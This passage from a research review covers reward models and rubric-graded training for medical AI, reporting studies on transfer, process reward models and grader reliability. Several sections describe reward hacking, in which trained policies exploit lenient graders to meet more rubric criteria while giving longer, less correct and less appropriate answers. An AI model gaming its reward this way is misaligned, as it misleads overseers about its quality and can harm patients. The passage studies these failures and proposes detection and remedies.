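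The remedy in the study, called ANCHOR, rests on the idea that the pretrained model already represents text in ways that help it judge many kinds of answer. Training on one dataset may overwrite these with features useful only there. ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and penalises the student for drifting from it:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,(D_a + D_b), \qquad D = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \right\rVert^2$$

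Here h_t is the student's hidden state for token t of an answer, the list of d numbers that its last layer passes to the scoring layer. The frozen copy's list for the same token is h_t^ref, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. D is the average squared difference between the two lists, calculated for answers a and b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The developer discards the frozen copy after training.

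With the penalty strength λ at 0.0001, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback and from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3. Stronger penalties did worse, presumably because they restricted the student's learning too much. Cruder ways of limiting training gained less on Anthropic Helpful, with 1.4 points from halving the rank of the LoRA tables and 2.3 from stopping early, compared with 6.7 from ANCHOR.

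These gains come mostly from reducing the harm done by weak labels rather than from better transfer to a new dataset. Over all 24 transfers, a student-sized model trained on the source's original labels scored 5.2 points lower on average than one trained on the target's. Training on a teacher's labels instead lowered the score by another 1.15 points. ANCHOR cut that additional drop to 0.23 points but barely changed the 5.2-point drop. In one case, ANCHOR lowered the score of the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 from 59.4% to 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the penalty strength or the layer didn't fix this. Original labels didn't help there either, since the Qwen model trained on them scored 58.4%, below its much smaller teacher.

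The method added about 14% to training time in one typical run, so a hospital could try it with little extra training time. But Le and colleagues tested it on helpfulness and harmlessness data, not on medical data. The pretrained model's representations would be worth protecting only if they already distinguished sound from unsound clinical advice.

### What happens to the policy

A policy trained on preferences from one domain can also work in another. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two open models and tested the policies, not the reward models, on three shifts: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary and answer with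 a human one.

A Llama policy trained with the preference method KTO on Reddit data alone improved about as much on news as on Reddit posts. Training raised its win rate against the human summary from 45% to 81% on Reddit posts and from 16% to 51% on news. Most of what the policy learned from Reddit therefore carried over, and the 30-point gap between the final scores mainly reflects how hard the human news summaries were to beat. A medical test also needs a comparison with the untrained model, because a low score after transfer may only mean that the medical cases are harder.

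The biggest gains came from pseudo-labels. A larger model wrote new replies to prompts from the target domain, and the researchers counted each one as better than the dataset's own reply. GRPO, one of the preference methods, trains a policy on a reward model's scores. With GRPO, the Llama policy won 59% of news comparisons after training on Reddit preferences and 80% after training on pseudo-labels. But imitating the larger model's summaries without a reward model gave 83%, so the gain is little evidence that the reward model judges summaries well.

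In medicine, using pseudo-labels would mean treating a large model's advice as better than the doctor's in every case. ChiMed-GPT's labels follow the opposite rule, but both approaches have the same weakness because nobody judges the individual replies. Karouzos and colleagues also found that pseudo-labels made the policies' replies to the same prompt much less varied.

### Ranking reward models by their disputes

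A developer choosing between existing reward models for a new domain could run them on its own questions and look at where they disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, built a contest on this principle. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models, and had ten reward models score them. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they looked for the pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy between reward models A and B:

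$$\left|\,[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)]\,\right|$$

If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3, and B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the differences are 0.6 and −0.3, so the discrepancy between the models is 0.9. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, chose the better answer in the ten cases with the largest discrepancies. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the wins and losses into a ranking.

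Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it has one of the highest scores on RewardBench 2. When two models disagree about a pair, only one can be right, so the average over all models has to be close to 50%, and here it is 49.9%. A score of 24.9% on disputed pairs therefore doesn't mean that the model is wrong on three quarters of all pairs. It may have been right on nearly all of the many pairs that no model disputed.

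Luo and colleagues take the reshuffled ranking as a sign that fixed benchmarks overstate how well some reward models generalise. That may be right, but the ranking also depends on a single language model's judgments and on how the scores are rescaled. With this rescaling, one extreme score pushes a model's other scores closer together and changes which pairs count as disputes. The formula can also select a pair where both models score the same answer higher, if the gap is much larger for one model than for the other.

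The winning reward model isn't a safe choice for specialist work either, since it picked the better counselling reply in only 69.2% of the PsyCoPref pairs. A hospital would learn more by running the comparison on its own questions, with clinicians instead of Claude. Fifty pairs on which two reward models disagree could show which model to prefer, but not how accurate either one is.

### Reward models that check each step

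An answer can be right by luck. In one example from *MedPRMBench*, a chain of reasoning about a tumour includes an invented blood-test result, relies on it for several steps and still arrives at the correct diagnosis. A reward model that scores only the conclusion would score this chain highly. A process reward model scores every step, usually as the probability that the step is correct, and developers can use these scores to train a policy or choose among several chains.

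The method began in mathematics, where people labelled each step by hand. Math-Shepherd, a later model, replaced the human labellers with sampling. A language model finishes the solution many times from each step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes that step's label. If nine attempts in ten succeed from step 3 but only two in ten from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. According to *MedPRMBench*, the developers of Med-PRM, a medical process reward model from 2025, object that such labels undervalue sound early steps when the attempt later goes wrong. They instead have a language model judge each step with the help of retrieved medical texts.

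If reasoning skill carried over freely, a model trained on mathematics could check medical reasoning without any medical labels. *MedPRMBench* tested this on 6,500 medical questions, each with one sound chain of reasoning and one containing deliberate errors reviewed by physicians. It first checked whether six existing models could roughly reproduce their published results in mathematics. Three could not, so the paper gives no medical scores for them. The table shows the other three beside Med-PRM's released model and a new model trained for the paper on separate questions from the same benchmark.

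| Process reward model | Trained on | Wrong medical steps flagged | Correct medical steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 31.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Mathematics | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | Mathematics | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Med-PRM-Reward | Medicine | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| New model, built on Qwen3-8B | This benchmark | 75.7% | 4.8% |

The RLHFlow model flagged wrong and correct steps at almost the same rate, so its output was nearly useless. The other two mathematical models flagged wrong steps far more often than correct ones. PRM800K was about 16 times as likely to flag a wrong step as a correct one, but it hardly flagged anything. Some of its ability to detect errors may have carried over while its threshold did not. All of these models classify a step as wrong when its predicted probability of being correct is below 0.5. A few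 hundred labelled medical steps might be enough to find a better cut-off, though changing the cut-off wouldn't fix the RLHFlow model.

### From medicine to mathematics

Transfer looked better in the opposite direction, from medicine to mathematics. The new model, trained on 6,870 medical questions, scored 55.3 on ProcessBench and 64.3 on PRMBench, two mathematical benchmarks (PRMBench is unrelated to the counselling benchmark *PRMB*). It beat six of the nine mathematical models on each. Before the medical training, Qwen3-8B had scored 10.8 and 29.6.

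The jump overstates how much the model learned from medical training. Before this training, Qwen3-8B wasn't a process reward model, and its score swung with the wording of the prompt. The researchers therefore also compared the two versions on PRMBench at a threshold where both accepted about 98% of correct steps. The trained version caught 24.7% of the errors, about three times as many as the untrained version, which caught about 8%.

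The Qwen model's knowledge of mathematics must have come from its backbone. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the same medical training, it did slightly better than Qwen on the medical test but much worse on ProcessBench, where it scored 25.2. Both models apparently learned from the medical examples to look for faulty steps, but could do so only in subjects they already knew.

*MedPRMBench* concludes that transfer is easier from medicine to mathematics than the reverse. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the models tested in each direction had different backbones. The two Qwen mathematical models are derived from a language model specialised in mathematics, which may have less medical knowledge than Qwen3-8B. A fairer test would train Qwen3-8B on mathematical steps and evaluate it on the medical chains.

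### From planted errors to real ones

The new model's high score also depends on deliberately planted errors. A simple word-frequency classifier, shown one step at a time without the question, rated a planted error as more likely to be wrong than a correct step of the same length and position about 75% of the time. The planted errors evidently differ in wording from correct steps, and a reward model could use those differences as a shortcut.

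The reward model finds three-quarters of planted errors, but it does poorly on a better test, which is choosing among chains of reasoning that nobody has altered. The researchers had three medical or general policies each write 64 chains for every question in two sets of medical exam questions, then scored each chain by its weakest step. Choosing the highest-scoring chain was less accurate than a simple majority vote in five of six settings. With the Meerkat-8B policy on MedQA, for example, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 75.8% for the majority vote. Weighting the votes by score improved accuracy in all six settings, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but only one of these gains was clearly larger than chance.

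### Merging a reward model with a medical language model

A hospital may have no preference pairs but have access to a language model that someone has already trained on medical text. If that model and a general reward model started from the same pretrained model, a developer can merge them by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{reward}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{medical}}$$

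Suppose a weight was 1.00 in the shared starting model, rose to 1.10 in the reward model and fell to 0.96 in the medical one. With λ at 0.5, the merged weight is 1.03. The final scoring layer comes from the reward model alone, since the medical model has none. The merged model is meant to keep the reward model's judgement and add the medical model's knowledge. Merging takes almost no computation and no patient records, although the medical model's weights may still leak some of its training data.

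As in federated training, the weakness is that averaging dilutes what each model learned. Le and colleagues tested the simplest version, averaging a reward model with the unchanged pretrained model. A Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset before averaging. With three-quarters of its training changes kept, it scored 75.4% and did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but with only half kept, it fell to 56.8%. A reward model trained on RAIL fell less, from 90.2% to 85.0%. A developer would therefore need some labelled medical pairs to choose λ, even though merging uses none. The experiment also didn't test whether medical knowledge would survive the averaging, because the second model had none to add.

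### Interference between domains

Training one judge on several domains at once can make it worse at each than a specialist. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, measured this with generative judges. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts, and added domains one at a time. The table gives its accuracy on the matching parts of RewardBench.

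| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by nearly five points and lowered it on safety by three. How well training carries over seems to depend on whether the domains reward similar habits. Checking each line of an argument helps with a program, but perhaps not with deciding whether a request is dangerous. Accuracy in mathematics then fell by almost four points as the other domains were added to the training, though it stayed well above its starting level.

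Su and colleagues attribute the loss to partly conflicting weight changes from different domains. Suppose training on mathematics changes two weights in the direction (3, 1), and training on safety changes them in the direction (−2, 3). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the results gives −6 + 3 = −3, and a negative total means that a small step for one domain undoes some progress in the other. With equal shares, the mathematical half of the update improves mathematics by an amount proportional to ½ × (3² + 1²) = 5, and the safety half reduces that gain by ½ × 3 = 1.5. The conflict is harder to repair because the reward depends only on the final verdict and can't show which part of the reasoning went wrong.

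### Distilling specialists into one judge

*RM-OPD* trains a separate specialist for each domain, then teaches a single student from all of them. The student writes its own critique of two answers, and the specialist for that domain rates each token. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is the logarithm of 0.6/0.3, about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the signal is about −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. The student therefore gets feedback throughout its reasoning instead of a single score at the end.

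The table compares judges built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each figure averages a benchmark's scores for mathematics, code and safety, except that the figures for RewardBench 2 leave out code and those for JudgeBench, another public test of judges, leave out safety.

| Benchmark | Three separate specialists | One judge, mixed training | One judge, taught by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 72.6% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
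| RewardBench | 92.0% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.8% | 61.6% | 69.1% |
| JudgeBench | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.3% |

The student recovers most of what mixed training loses, but the developer has to train four models instead of one. Mixed training may do less harm in other settings. The counselling pairs didn't reduce general accuracy, perhaps because those reward models learned directly from preference pairs rather than through reinforcement learning.

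The student's critiques of mathematics were long and made up 63% of all the text it wrote, compared with 15% for safety. When Su and colleagues let each domain count in proportion to its text, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and did not improve on mathematics. When a hospital mixes a small medical set with general data, the medical pairs could lose influence in the same way if the judge writes less about them, even with equal numbers of pairs from each domain.

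None of the three specialists was medical, and the recipe requires a good specialist to start with. A hospital with 3,000 pairs would have to train a medical specialist before distillation could help it add medical judgement to a general judge.

### Transfer within medicine

Hospitals most need to know whether judgement carries over from one part of medicine to another. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *MedPRMBench* that left out one type of error at a time. *MedPRMBench* removed every training question whose faulty reasoning chain skipped a safety check, such as asking about allergies. It compared the resulting model with one trained on the same number of questions, about a quarter of which contained such errors. The model trained without these errors caught them 20 percentage points less often. For skipped prerequisites, where the reasoning omits a step that later ones depend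 on, the difference was seven points.

The two gaps barely changed the overall score, because each type makes up a small part of the test. The score changed by 0.6 points for safety checks and not at all for prerequisites. A reward model can therefore keep its average accuracy at a new hospital and still miss the kind of error that its training data lacked.

This experiment left out types of error rather than specialties, and the studies of chat datasets, policies and distilled specialists used no medical preference data. None of them shows whether training on 3,000 dermatology pairs would make a reward model better or worse at judging cardiology answers.

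## Judging with rubrics and large general models

A hospital with few preference pairs can have its experts write a rubric listing what a good answer must do, then have a large general model check answers against it. The grader needs no medical preference pairs. Even without a rubric, GPT-4o came within two points of GFRIEND on the iCliniq pairs. The best graders of 2026 agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Using rubric scores as a training reward is riskier. In two 2026 studies, medical policies trained on these scores met more of the criteria, but language models that judged the answers without the rubric mostly preferred the policy without this training.

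### Four criteria for a feverish baby

Suppose a parent writes that her baby has a fever and asks how much paracetamol to give. A paediatrician writes four criteria for the replies, one with a negative weight because it describes a fault. The grader then marks each criterion true or false for each reply.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent assessment | +10 | True | True |
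| Asks for the baby's age and weight | +7 | True | False |
| Recommends regular feeds | +3 | False | True |
| Gives a dose without knowing the weight | −8 | False | True |

The usual score is the sum of the weights marked true, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here w_i is a criterion's weight, and s_i is 1 if the grader marks it true and 0 if not. Reply A scores 17/20, or 0.85. Reply B scores (10 + 3 − 8)/20, or 0.25. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, uses this formula and counts any negative total as zero.

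*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives credit for avoiding a fault and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Reply A would score 25/28, or 0.89, and reply B 13/28, or 0.46. A blank reply would score 0.29 because it doesn't give a dose.

### From rubric scores to a trained policy

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO compared each score with the group's average. For example, if a group has four answers that score 0.85, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, the average is 0.50. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, while the second has no effect because its score equals the average.

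The researchers tried adding up the weights and, separately, having the grader read the whole list and give one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall. They used it for the rubric results below, which come from training on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 without guidance | 23.9% |
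| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model given a good answer to work from wrote criteria about as useful as the physicians' own. Without one, its criteria worked barely better than rating each answer against a reference. Experts may therefore be able to supply answers, which hospitals already have, and let a model draft many of the criteria.

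These scores are now outdated. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and test answers, so the policy could have scored higher by learning that model's grading patterns. Mahmoud and colleagues later used the same model as their example of a weak grader.

### A medical reward model with several scores

Calling a large model to grade every answer is expensive. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) at a medical data company in Shanghai trained a separate reward model to do the grading. It scores each answer separately on several dimensions, such as information quality and diagnostic reasoning.

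For the training data, language models generated questions for many combinations of dimension, clinical situation and specialty, then the criteria and most of the answers. People altered some answers to break a standard, for example by changing a dose. A strong model such as GPT-4 scored every answer on each dimension, and the researchers kept the best, the worst and one in between.

The reward model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, v_a, and a written description of the dimension into another, v_d. The score is

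$$s = \frac{v_a \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_d \rVert}$$

With v_a = (2, 1) and v_d = (3, 4), the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. Putting in a different description gives the same answer a score on a different dimension. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the three pairs that the best, middle and worst answers form, and adds a penalty:

$$\left[L_{\text{best, worst}} - \left(L_{\text{best, middle}} + L_{\text{middle, worst}}\right)\right]^2$$

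Jin and colleagues say this penalty stops the model from exaggerating the gaps between answers, but as printed it encourages exaggeration, because the penalty shrinks as the gaps grow. It is 0.25 when the middle answer is one point from each of the others, and 0.009 when it is three points from each.

A policy built on Qwen3-32B and trained with these scores reached 62.7 on HealthBench, 45% above its starting score, and 44.7 on the hard subset. But the researchers first fine-tuned it on the best answers and don't report its score at that stage, so the reward model's share of the gain is unknown. They also claim to have cut expert labour by more than 90%, but don't report how many hours the experts worked. The policy's reward is the sum of the dimension scores, so a friendly tone can offset poor triage.

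### Graders that match physicians but rarely abstain

In the German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues, all ten physicians marked the same 200 of the 3,800 questions. On these, Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the nine AI graders, matched the physicians' majority on 87.8% of answers, while the average physician matched the majority of the other nine physicians on 88.3%. The researchers warn that overlapping margins of error don't prove the model and the physicians are equally good. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.5% and Gemma 3 4B 69.2%. A majority vote of five models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

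Four of the graders showed a large bias towards their own answers, marking them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other families did. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4 to 12 points. A hospital should therefore avoid a grader from the same family as the model it is training.

The models were also less cautious than the physicians. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. The two smallest models abstained most, on 4% to 6% of answers, but didn't consistently abstain more on harder questions. A hospital could restore some of this caution by running two graders from different model families and sending their disagreements to a clinician, though this wouldn't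 catch mistakes that both graders make.

Consultations are harder to grade than exam answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on the HealthBench cases that physicians had graded. Its macro-F1 agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It matched the physicians on emergency referrals but scored 0.45 to their 0.57 on the criteria for complex responses. OpenAI reports 0.71 for the older GPT-4.1, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better grader.

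### A grader that runs inside the hospital

*ClinConsensus* includes a grader with eight billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run itself. It was trained on about 33,700 verdicts, each on a single HealthBench criterion. Two physicians had agreed on some of these verdicts, and a large language model supplied the rest, so the grader is only partly distilled from a larger model.

The local grader was tested on 285 Chinese cases, each with answers from 15 models. Physicians had checked every answer against 30 criteria, giving 128,250 verdicts. The local grader's macro-F1 was 0.765, compared with 0.775 for GPT-5.1 and 0.815 for GPT-4.1.

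The loss is uneven, which matters more than its average size. On differential diagnosis, GPT-4.1 ranked ERNIE-5.0 first with 41.5 and Qwen-Plus fourth with 40.8. The local grader ranked Qwen-Plus first with 39.1 and ERNIE-5.0 third with 33.8. A hospital choosing between these two models would get opposite answers from the two graders, although the paper calls the rankings highly consistent and the shifts modest.

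### When the grader gives credit too easily

A policy in training will find answers that the grader overrates. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

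With GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, all three checkers rejected 39% of the new credits (counted by weight) early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 under the weak grader and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong grader it was still rising at the end.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as asking for the baby's age but not the weight. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but different, such as "see a doctor" in place of "go to hospital now". Splitting compound criteria and wording them exactly should prevent some of these errors.

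The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without outside graders. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the test measures how much less likely it finds each one when the rubric is hidden:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

with each logarithm averaged over the answer's tokens. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, two medical and two scientific, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the three checkers. The weak grader's own score kept rising to the end, or nearly so, and gave no sign of when to stop.

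### Meeting more criteria and answering worse

A better grader doesn't solve the whole problem. The three checkers preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

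Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. In their sample, 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Listing every way an answer can mislead is harder than listing the facts it should contain.

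When hospital physicians answered 250 of the *ClinConsensus* cases in their usual style, they met an average of seven of the 30 rubric criteria, according to a grader based on GPT-5.1. So a policy that learns to meet 25 will write answers quite unlike a doctor's.

Another explanation, given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is that adding up points lets a reply make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose the paediatrician adds five more criteria worth 3 points each, on matters such as room temperature and clothing, which brings the total of the positive weights to 35. Reply A still earns 17 points and now scores 0.49. A long reply that asks for age and weight and covers all six minor points, but never mentions urgent assessment, earns 25 and scores 0.71.

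The researchers tested for this incentive on answers to 300 clinical cases before any training. Naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with the summed score. On HealthBench, its score on each question's own criteria (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a set of physicians' criteria kept out of training (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

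DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than a clinician, judged both measures. Without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The two judges agree that training did harm but differ on how much. Part of the untrained model's high appropriateness came from cautious answers that left out most of what the cases required.

### Changing how the criteria are combined

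If adding up the criteria causes the harm, combining them differently should reduce it. The study tested this with the same questions and training method. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria summed, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
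| One overall rating from the full list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. Even the best version recovered less than 40%, so Mahmoud and colleagues may still be right that the rubrics omit too much. Credit still adds up across groups, and the policy trained on the rewritten groups still wrote about three times as much as the untrained model. The single overall rating did as well as the new method and is simpler.

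*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training reward and independent quality scores diverged in medicine and science. As another remedy, it proposes randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports that fine-tuning the same model on released answers, each the best of six by rubric score, worked better than training with any of these rewards. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, measured on slightly different sets of questions. However, a stronger model may have written those answers, and accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Still, using a rubric to choose good examples may be safer than training a model to raise its rubric score.

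### Rubrics or a domain reward model

Rubrics don't always save expert time. At five minutes a pair, clinicians can label 3,000 preference pairs in 250 hours. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, and if writing that many takes 20 minutes, the same 250 hours covers only 750 questions. But a rubric can be used to grade any number of answers, including ones a policy generates later, whereas a preference label covers only two. When a guideline changes, a hospital can edit the criterion instead of relabelling its pairs. Rubrics save much more expert time if a model drafts the criteria from doctors' existing answers and clinicians only correct them.

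A reward model is cheaper to run than a rubric grader. Each run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question. That produced 153,600 answers to grade, most of them against 20 to 30 criteria. A scalar reward model with eight billion parameters processes each answer only once.

The choice of grader matters most for privacy. Using an outside provider's grader means sending patients' messages out of the hospital, but some open models, which the hospital can run itself, are nearly as good. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the majority of the three checkers on 90.4% of criteria, compared with 92.6% for GPT-5. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9% because it gave credit far too easily, so a hospital has to test a grader before relying on it. A general model that never trained on the hospital's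 records can't leak them, and it uses none of the privacy budget that a private reward model would need, but the policy can still leak the questions it trains on.

A domain reward model's one clear advantage is that it can learn standards nobody wrote down. A clinician comparing two whole replies will notice that one puts the referral after two pages of advice, even if no criterion mentions it. But the reward model may learn a habit instead of the standard, as Sword Health's did when it rewarded constant questions. With a rubric, developers can see which criterion the policy is exploiting and rewrite it.

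None of these experiments compared a rubric with preference pairs that took clinicians the same number of hours to produce, so we don't know which gives the better judge. Meanwhile, a hospital that trains a model on rubric scores could have clinicians compare a few hundred whole answers from before and during training, without seeing the rubric, and stop training when the clinicians begin to prefer the earlier answers.
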